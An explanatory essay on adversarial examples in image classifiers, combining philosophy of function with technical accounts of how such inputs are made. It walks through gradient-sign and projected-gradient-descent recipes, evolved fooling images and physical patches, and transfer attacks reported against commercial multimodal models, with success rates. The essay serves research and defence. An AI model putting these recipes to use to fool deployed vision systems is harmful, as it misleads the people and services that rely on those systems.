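# What learned systems are for: adversarial inputs that imitate the intended class

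## What does it mean to say that a learned system is for something?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "gibbon" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their makers collect photographs that people have labelled and run a training procedure that adjusts the network until its labels agree with the human ones. They do not write rules for telling a panda from a gibbon. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but they give confident wrong labels to pictures that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes too slightly for anyone to see. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples.

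Suppose a network of this kind has learned to label pandas, and someone gives it a photograph of a gibbon with every pixel changed by a tiny amount. People still see a gibbon, but the network labels the picture "panda". Whether the network has made a mistake depends on what it was supposed to do, which is less obvious than what the picture shows. Its makers wanted it to find pandas, but the training procedure kept whatever settings gave the right labels on one particular set of photographs, and that may not be the same task.

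### What training does

A digital photograph is a list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in each colour. A neural network is a long formula that turns this list into a score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training set is the collection of labelled photographs. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. It is close to zero when the network places nearly all its confidence in the right answer, and large when it places that confidence in a wrong one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the picture and y for the correct label.

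The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how steeply the loss rises or falls when that parameter increases slightly. Training computes this gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the training set.

The same loss also has a gradient with respect to x, the picture, with the parameters held fixed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, this gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity to reduce the loss for a chosen label, and the quickest method then shifts all the pixels at once. So someone who wants the network to label a photograph of a gibbon "panda" doesn't need to know anything about pandas, only to have access to the network and choose a label.

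Some systems learn from rewards instead of labels. A reward is a number, such as the points a program has just scored in a video game, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Unlike a label, which gives the right answer, a reward only scores the answer the system produced. People who train with rewards can likewise end up with something other than what they wanted.

### Imitation and camouflage

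A classifier's intended class is the set of things that the people who build or use it want it to pick out. For the label "panda", the intended class is pictures of pandas. A mimic is an input outside the intended class that the system accepts as a member. It doesn't have to resemble a member to people, so the altered picture of a gibbon is a mimic of a panda even though it looks like a panda to no one. How the input was produced doesn't matter either, so an untouched snapshot of a football in long grass would also be a mimic if the system labelled it "panda".

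A system that recognizes pandas can make two kinds of error. It can accept something that isn't a panda (false acceptance), which an impostor relies on, or it can reject a real panda (false rejection), which something in camouflage relies on.

The best-known picture in the field is both a miss and a mimic. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image-classifying network. They changed each pixel value by .007, which on that network's scale corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image file. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the clean image is a panda, and the network classifies the altered one as a gibbon. The altered image is a miss for "panda" and a mimic for "gibbon", since it contains no gibbon.

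There are two recipes for altering a picture, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets them side by side. One moves the pixels so as to raise the loss for the correct label. The other moves them so as to lower the loss for a label that the attacker has picked. The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues give is of the former kind: it pushes the picture away from "panda", and no gibbon appears in it anywhere. Their picture began as camouflage, then, and it turned into imitation because a classifier that must give every picture some label can't turn a panda away without accepting it as something else. (A detector that answers only yes or no to "panda" can miss one without taking it for anything in particular.)

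Animals make the same double error. In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, the philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a bird that misrepresents a crocodile as a log. The bird has missed a predator and accepted a false log, and Garson says this is because a device in its brain is not responding to predators as it should. We need to explain what "should" means here, for both birds and networks.

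### "How come?" and "what for?"

The question "Why does the altered gibbon get the label 'panda'?" has two readings, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished in *The Evolution of Reasons* (2014). Someone who asks "how come?" wants to know what process produced something, and the answer need not mention a purpose. Someone who asks "what for?" wants a reason. Dennett later illustrated the first with the question of why ice floats and the second with the question of why a stranger is holding out a camera.

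We can answer "how come?" for the gibbon in full detail by listing the pixel changes, following them through the formula, and watching the score for "panda" overtake the rest. But we still would not know whether the network had failed at anything.

Dennett thinks it is legitimate to ask what a thing without a mind is for, because in his account natural selection begins with causes and ends up with reasons. In a 1983 article he used the example of moths with eye spots on their wings. No moth ever thought of the trick, but the spots are there because they deceive predators. This explanation can be checked, since it implies that we shouldn't expect to find eye spots where the predators are bats and not birds. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts the explanation but dislikes Dennett's name for such reasons, "free-floating rationales", because he thinks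 it makes a thing out of an observer's concept. He still holds that the concept fits a pattern in the world. So one can ask what a network's "panda" response is for without assuming that the network thinks about pandas.

### Three senses of function

When philosophers discuss what a thing is for, they mostly call it the thing's function. The simplest theory is that a thing's function is whatever it does. Garson often hears this from biologists, and he has two objections. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't their function. And a stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food. Three more complex theories are easier to defend.

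The selected-effect function of a thing is the effect for which natural selection, learning or training kept or copied it in the past. A heart's function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and breed, which explains why there are hearts now. The thumping sound is only a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed philosophical defence of this idea, in the 1970s. On Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This is too broad, as the example of a man who grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current shows. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does, but nobody would call that the function of his grip. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which she framed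 for physiology, explicitly includes selection: an organ's function is to do what organs of its type did that contributed to the ancestors' fitness and caused selection to favour the genotype behind it. It is unsettled how far the idea extends beyond natural selection, so we can't assume that adjusting a network's parameters counts.

The intended function of a thing is what the people who design, deploy or use it mean it to do. The stock example is a screwdriver. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, examines John Searle's view that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one, whereas its mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks. Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver, even though it can turn a screw. But Kroes finds nothing in Searle's account that would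 rule the coin out, because it has the right physical features and the person using it intends it to turn the screw. Designers and users can also want different things from the same object, which will matter for classifiers that one company trains and another deploys.

The causal-role function of a part is what it now contributes to a capacity of the whole, whatever its history. The idea comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). On this account, we explain what a system can do by breaking that capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. If a good explanation of this kind appeals to a part's capacity to do φ, then doing φ is the part's function relative to that explanation. For example, the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body, and the explanation of how it does this appeals to the heart's capacity to pump, so the heart functions as a pump. A part's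 function may change when we explain a different capacity. Cummins allows that if some psychological disposition depended on the sound of the heartbeat, it would not be odd to call the heart a noise-maker in that context. By the same reasoning, a screwdriver that is only ever used to lever the lids off paint tins has that role in the painter's kit, whatever the manufacturer intended.

The selected-effect and causal-role views differ most sharply over the role of history. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a heart that forms by chance in a swamp and is identical, molecule for molecule, to an ordinary one. It pumps, but on the selected-effect view pumping cannot be its function, because nothing ever selected it. Ramana takes this as a sign that the theory answers the wrong question, and that one should look at how the matter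 is arranged now. Steve also finds the conclusion unattractive, though he notes that many philosophers accept it. Similarly, if somebody hit on the panda network's parameters by rolling dice, the resulting network would label the same gibbon "panda", but on the selected-effect view it would not be for anything.

### Which of these can a thing fail at?

Selected effects and intentions both set a standard that a thing can fail to meet, because neither depends on what the thing can currently do. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, since pumping is why hearts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* reports that the philosopher Ruth Millikan similarly holds that a device someone intended as a can opener is still supposed to open cans, even if it turns out that it can't.

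Causal roles set no such standard, at least on the strict reading. Cummins requires that a part be capable of the effect, so a heart that can't pump does not have pumping as its causal-role function and can't fail to perform it. Some defenders of the approach allow for a kind of malfunction by counting what is statistically unusual as abnormal. Cummins recognized that people talk differently about devices. Someone may properly say that a gadget's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent any, as long as they mean that its designer intended it to. He set this usage aside for scientific purposes, partly because real and intended function can differ, and gave complex computers as one example.

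Here, saying that a system is "supposed to" do something allows that it can malfunction, but does not imply that the effect is good or that anyone ought to want it. For example, Garson says the function of the protein coat on the parasite that causes sleeping sickness is to evade the host's immune system. A trained network might likewise have a function that none of its makers would have chosen.

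### Two verdicts on the gibbon

It helps to distinguish what the panda network responds to, what training shaped it to respond to, and what people want it to respond to. Experiments can answer the first question, and they show that the network responds to the altered gibbon as well as to pandas. But if we assume that training shaped the network to respond to whatever it does respond to, no response can be an error. The Stanford entry on mental content describes a similar problem in human perception, in which someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. On a crude theory that a mental representation stands for whatever causes it, this one stands for cats or crumpled paper, so the person has seen correctly. Likewise, if the "panda" label stood for pandas or altered gibbons, it would be correct when applied to the altered gibbon. If we instead assume that training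 shaped the network to respond to whatever people want it to, every mimic counts as an error by definition, and we learn nothing about what training did.

On one view, the network has made a mistake, because the label "panda" is for pandas. The network's makers intended this, the training pictures with that label showed pandas, and training kept the network's settings because they classified those pictures correctly. The altered picture of a gibbon is outside the class, but the network labeled it a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues take a similar view when they conclude that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compare what the training algorithms have built to a Potemkin village, a false front that works on natural pictures but is exposed by other inputs.

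On the rival view, the network has not malfunctioned. Training adjusted it to respond to whatever numerical patterns in the images went with the label. If the altered image of a gibbon contains some of the patterns that went with "panda", the network has responded as it was trained to. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves observe that ordinary training does not specify that the network should resist such alterations. On this view, the makers wanted a panda detector but trained a detector of something that usually accompanies pandas, and the mistake about the gibbon is theirs.

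## How are inputs found that imitate a class?

A search for mimics uses the same loss as training, but it holds the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture.

### The targeted objective

Let x be a photograph of a gibbon and let t be the target label, "panda". The search looks for a change δ, with one number for each pixel value, that solves this problem:

minimise J(θ, x + δ, t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

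Here J is the loss for the target label instead of the correct one. The bound ε limits how much any pixel value may change. Without it, the solution could be a photograph of a panda, which is not a mimic. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The search must also keep every value within the range the file can store.

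Limiting the largest change to any one value is a convention, and other limits produce different alterations. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin work out the best small change under each limit in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Under a limit on the largest single change, every pixel value moves by the full ε. Under a limit on the sum of the changes, only the value with the steepest slope moves, and it uses the whole allowance. Under a limit on the ordinary geometric length of the change, each value moves in proportion to its slope.

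*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced an early and influential version of this search, which fixes the target label and looks for the smallest change to the input that produces it. The researchers minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where x is the input, r is the change, l is the target label and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, is slow because it estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, but it worked on every network they tried. They got AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to label a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps.

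They also compared their changes with random noise, using MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced this to zero, which shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

### One step: the gradient-sign method

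Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step. In its targeted form, the gradient-sign method goes like this:

1. Feed the gibbon into the network and compute the loss for "panda".
2. Compute the slope of that loss with respect to every pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find the slopes for the parameters, gives all of them in one backward pass.
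3. Throw away the sizes of the slopes and keep only their signs.
4. Lower each pixel value by ε if its slope is positive, and raise it by ε if its slope is negative.
5. Cut off any value that has left the permitted range.

As a formula, the new picture is x − ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t)), where ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes. (To push a picture away from its correct label instead, put that label in place of t and change the minus to a plus.)

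For a small change, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of slope times movement. Each value may move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the loss falls most when every value moves the full distance in its downhill direction, even where the slope is shallow. The sizes of the slopes therefore aren't needed to choose the change. The loss falls by about ε times the sum of those sizes.

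### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The slopes at x describe the loss only near x. This doesn't matter for a linear model because its slopes give the same direction everywhere, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). For a nonlinear model, the best direction can change as the input moves away from x, and one large step may overshoot.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

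xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, t)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Say a pixel value starts at 100, the bound ε is 8 and the step α is 2. If its slope keeps the same sign, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope changes sign halfway, the value turns back, which the one-step method can't do. The search usually starts from a random point within the bound, which makes it less likely to get stuck where the loss is flat.

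*AuxBlocks* (2019) treats the repeated gradient-sign method and projected gradient descent as essentially the same. It credits *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) with the conjecture that no attack relying only on slopes is stronger. The 2017 paper also trains networks on the pictures that the search finds, which is called adversarial training. Even if the conjecture is right, a search can fail when there are mimics nearby, because following the slopes from its starting points may not reach them.

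### Why do tiny changes add up?

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results to get a score. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the picture shows a panda. If a picture's score is −1, the probability is about 0.27, and the classifier labels it "not a panda".

Moving every input by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score (up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative) adds only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per input. But there are 1,000 inputs, so together they add 2. The score rises from −1 to +1, the probability of "panda" rises to about 0.73, and the classifier outputs "panda".

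If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of these contributions would cancel. The score would typically shift by about 0.06, which is why random noise has so little effect on it.

In general, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights average 0.02 in size, moving each input by a single brightness step of 1/255 would add almost 12 to the score. Weights may well be smaller when there are more inputs, but even if they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the total still increases with n.

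Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, rather than to their extreme nonlinearity, as others had guessed. They argued that a linear model with enough input dimensions has adversarial examples too, and that designers deliberately build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train.

Their experiments fit this account. A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99% after one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25. With the same ε, a deeper network for all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a step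 of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also disputed a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. When they moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong label held over a wide stretch. When a linear classifier and the deeper network both mislabelled a picture altered to fool the deeper one, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deep network behaved much like a linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues say this similarity accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

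A different argument, from geometry, doesn't assume that the classifier is linear. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, where the northern half is one class and the southern half the other. In high dimensions, nearly all the points lie close to the equator. With 10,000 dimensions and a radius of 1, at least 99% of them are within 0.1 of it, so a small push is enough to change the label that even a perfect classifier gives. But a point that crosses the equator now belongs to the other class, so it isn't a mimic. The example explains why labels can be fragile in high dimensions, but not why a network labels a picture that still shows a gibbon as a panda.

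### Fooling images

The searches described so far start from a photograph and stay close to it. A search can also start from any image and move any distance from it. Researchers use this kind of search to make fooling images, which people can't recognise but which a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such inputs for two networks: LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main method was evolutionary search, which uses the network's scores and doesn't need its gradients. The program keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. In each round, it picks one of these images, alters it at random and shows the result to the network. If the altered image scores higher for any class than that class's current best,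 it replaces that image.

They stored the images in two ways. In the direct form, each pixel value was a number that could mutate independently, and the results looked like television static. In the indirect form, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

LeNet was easier to fool than AlexNet. For every digit, evolution produced unrecognisable images within 50 generations that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, direct evolution reached a median confidence across classes of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images that scored at least 99%. Indirect evolution reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

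Dogs and cats were the hardest ImageNet classes to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. ImageNet contains an unusually large number of dog and cat pictures, so the network may have learned these classes better. ImageNet also divides them into many similar breeds. To score highly as a Japanese spaniel, an image has to score low as a Blenheim spaniel, because the confidences must add up to 100%.

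They also used gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise and adjusted its pixels to raise the score for a chosen class until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. Most of these images were also unrecognisable, but they looked quite different from the evolved ones.

The team had hoped for recognisable images. Their indirect form could produce them. On a website where people picked the images they liked, the same kind of formula had evolved pictures that both people and AlexNet could name. When the network did the picking, the images were mostly unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between classes. The region it labels "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish, and an image deep inside that region gets a confident label however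 little it resembles a starfish.

One remedy is to put the fooling images in a new class and retrain the network. For LeNet this failed even after 15 rounds, because evolution kept finding new images that scored 99.99%. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet had partly learned to spot the indirect form itself. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from the website into the fooling class.

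### The rubbish class

Goodfellow and colleagues use an older name, the rubbish class, for inputs that a person would put in none of the available classes. A classifier with no "none of these" option can still handle rubbish sensibly by spreading its confidence almost evenly over the labels. So having to choose a label doesn't explain why it would give one 99.99% confidence.

Inputs that imitate a class can also be found without a search. To measure how common they are, one experiment fed 10,000 samples of pure random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A deep network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a linear classifier made it on 59.8%.

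The noise imitated some classes more often than others. The deep network labelled 45.3% of its false digits "5" and none of them "8". A CIFAR-10 network labelled almost half of its false objects frogs and none of them trucks or aeroplanes. But a single gradient step from fresh noise could produce these missing classes. It succeeded every time for "truck" and 24.7% of the time for "aeroplane", the hardest class. So for these small pictures, anyone can imitate any class in a handful of tries, without evolution. Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that the rich patterns in the evolved images came from the way the search stored its images, and that much plainer ones would have fooled the network too.

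The radial basis function (RBF) network accepted none of the noise. A linear model's score keeps rising as the input moves further in the direction that favours a class, so the model can be most confident far from any training example. A simple RBF network measures how far the input is from each stored centre, and its confidence falls as that distance grows. Noise is far from every centre, so the network isn't confident that it belongs to any class.

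The same property helps against altered digits. The gradient-sign method still made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of them, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. The property also makes these networks generalise poorly, because a digit that has moved or changed shape is also far from the centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with the same resistance, but every one that resisted well did badly on its training set.

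### Glasses, stickers and ordinary photographs

An input that imitates a class can be a physical object. The search can change only a printable patch and leave the rest of the scene alone, and the patch may be as garish as the attacker likes. Bastounis and colleagues cite coin-sized stickers on objects, printed sheets on clothing, and glasses with coloured patterns that fool face recognition. When the target label is another person's name, the glasses let the wearer impersonate that person, and they don't need to go unnoticed if no human is checking.

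One can also find mimics without designing them, by running a classifier over many ordinary photographs and keeping the ones it confidently gets wrong. For example, a network might classify an untouched photograph of a football as a panda. Such errors matter for the question of function because they can't be blamed on an attacker or on an artificial input that nobody would meet in practice.

Related tests use changes that nobody has computed for a particular network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures with random noise, geometric masks, added objects, common kinds of image damage and changes of artistic style. The best model, DINOv2-G, still misclassified 10.3% of the pictures that it should have got right. The failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points with a tenfold increase in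 model size, and by about 3 with a tenfold increase in training pictures. These two figures partly overlap, because the larger models in the sample also tended to have more data. Six people shown pictures behind one of the most damaging masks chose correctly among ten classes more than 93% of the time, even when the mask was at its most opaque.

### How robust are current systems?

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly after an attack searches for the most damaging change within the bound. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods. It counts any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't measure how easily someone can imitate a chosen class.

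Without special training, a network's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on attacked inputs, can be zero. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones, when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

Adversarial training helps a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 specially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest of which date from 2024. These are the most robust for each set of pictures:

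| Test pictures | Bound on each pixel value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The protection reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary models that Bunzel lists score 99.5%, 96.08% and 91% on such pictures, although part of their lead comes from differences in design rather than from the special training.

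These figures apply only within the bound. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied pictures beyond it in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%, they ran an evolutionary search to steer an image generator towards pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, for instance one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

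Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, largely because the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with the person on every trial. People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. So for most of these pictures, one of the two robust classifiers gave a label that most people would reject. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

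Many people now use image recognition through multimodal models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. The companies that run the leading models don't publish the parameters, so an attacker can't compute the slopes. But Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network often fool others, including networks trained on different examples. An attacker can therefore run the search on freely available networks and submit the resulting picture to the closed model.

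In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to try to make ten leading commercial models describe a different, chosen picture. They counted an attempt as a success when another language model judged the description of the altered photograph similar enough to that of the chosen picture. With changes bounded by 16/255, they succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. They also tried smaller changes on six of the models, and the average success rate for those six fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255.

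Such success rates depend heavily on how much similarity counts as a success. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report rates of 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, also at 16/255, but they used a similarity threshold of 0.3, while Nie and colleagues used 0.5. When they instead required a description to contain or imply all three keywords for the target picture, the rates were 22%, 17% and 13%. The models often reported something related to the target, but much less often reported all of it.

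Letting a model reason for longer is not a reliable defence. Nie and colleagues found that their attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning. Newer models may still be harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that altered both pictures and their captions fooled two small GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5 Nano and 47% for GPT-5 Mini.

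## Do the imitations contain what the classifier learned from real examples?

Pictures altered to fool one network tend to fool others too. This would make more sense if the networks had all learned the same faint patterns from real photographs, and the search worked by adding those patterns to the picture, than if each alteration exploited a quirk of a single network. A picture of a gibbon altered to pass for a panda would then contain something that real panda photographs also contain, although people don't notice it in either.

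Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They studied perturbed inputs, which are slightly altered natural pictures.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes a picture and returns a number. A feature could measure how furry the picture looks, or detect a pattern of pixels that has no name. They consider two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

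A feature is useful to degree ρ, where ρ is above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over natural pictures x and their labels y. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign.

A feature is robustly useful to degree γ, where γ is above zero, if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The "inf" takes the lowest value over the permitted changes δ, so this is the feature's usefulness when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A feature is non-robust if it is useful on natural pictures but its average under attack is below zero.

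Suppose pandas are labeled +1 and gibbons −1, the two are equally common, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to two brightness steps. One feature measures the contrast between the fur around the eyes and the rest of the face, in units of 40 brightness steps. Before any attack, it is either +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can shift the feature by 4/40 = 0.1 by moving the eye patches and the rest of the face two steps in opposite directions. This lowers its usefulness to 0.7, so the feature is robust.

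Another feature measures a faint checkerboard pattern across the whole picture. It is also +1 or −1, but one unit is a single brightness step. It matches the label in 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9, higher than that of the eye patches. But the attacker can shift it by two units, which lowers its usefulness under attack to −1.1, so it is a non-robust feature.

Ordinary training gives the checkerboard more weight than the eye patches. Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is minus the average of y times the total. The slope of this loss with respect to a feature's weight is −E[y · f(x)], which is minus the feature's usefulness. A training step therefore raises the checkerboard's weight by 0.9 times the step size and the eye patches' weight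 by 0.8 times the step size. The calculation doesn't depend on how easily the feature changes or whether people can see it. Adversarial training instead computes the loss after the worst permitted change, so any weight on the checkerboard increases the loss.

Even the most accurate possible classifier can be vulnerable in this way. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose members form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. If the directions vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by the centre's position divided by the variance. Suppose pandas are centred at +10 and gibbons at −10 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 10. That direction gets a weight of 0.1. Along another, the centres are at +0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which gives a weight of 40. A typical panda scores 1 on the wide direction and 4 on the narrow one, for a total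 of 5. Moving it by 0.2 towards the gibbons along the narrow direction subtracts 8, so the classifier labels it a gibbon. The same move along the wide direction subtracts only 0.02.

### Filtering the training pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training pictures should produce a robust network without any adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this as follows:

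1. Train a network adversarially. Its second-to-last layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, which the last layer combines into scores. These numbers are the features that the robust network uses.
2. For each training picture, take another training picture at random and adjust its pixels until the robust network's list for it is as close as possible to the list for the original.
3. Give the adjusted picture the original's label.
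4. Train a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should come from the random starting picture, so it shouldn't go with the label. As a control, they built another set in the same way but used an ordinary network in the first step. These are the results on the CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Training | Correct on untouched pictures | Correct under changes up to 0.25 | Correct under changes up to 0.5 |
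|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the filtered pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The bounds limit the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

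The result rules out the idea that ordinary training makes networks fragile regardless of the data. The same procedure gave 48% on one set of pictures and 4% on another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues add in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that therefore no single ingredient of training, such as the network's design, can explain all of the fragility.

But training on the filtered pictures protects much less than adversarial training does, and the gap was larger in later tests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on filtered pictures classified 42.2% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

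Crawford and colleagues traced the gap to non-robust features that had come back. They ran the filtering procedure again with the new network in place of the robust one, and the pictures it produced mostly resembled their random starting pictures, as they do with an ordinary network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are typically entangled with the larger ones people recognise. If so, filtering can't easily remove the small patterns and keep the large ones, and a network trained in the ordinary way can learn the small ones again.

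### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests directly what the perturbed pictures contain:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class other than by looking at what the picture shows: either choose it at random or always take the next class on the list.
3. Use projected gradient descent to perturb the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
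4. Replace the correct label with the target label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, and test it on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

To people, the new training set looks mislabelled. In the next-class version on CIFAR-10, all the birds have the label "cat" and all the cats have the label "deer". The new network's only examples of "cat" are pictures of birds with a small perturbation, yet it learns to recognise cats.

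Ilyas and colleagues report the following accuracies on unmodified test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

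Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a network that relied on what people see would do worse than guessing, because it would call every cat a deer. The new network gave such shifted labels to only 16.2% of the test pictures.

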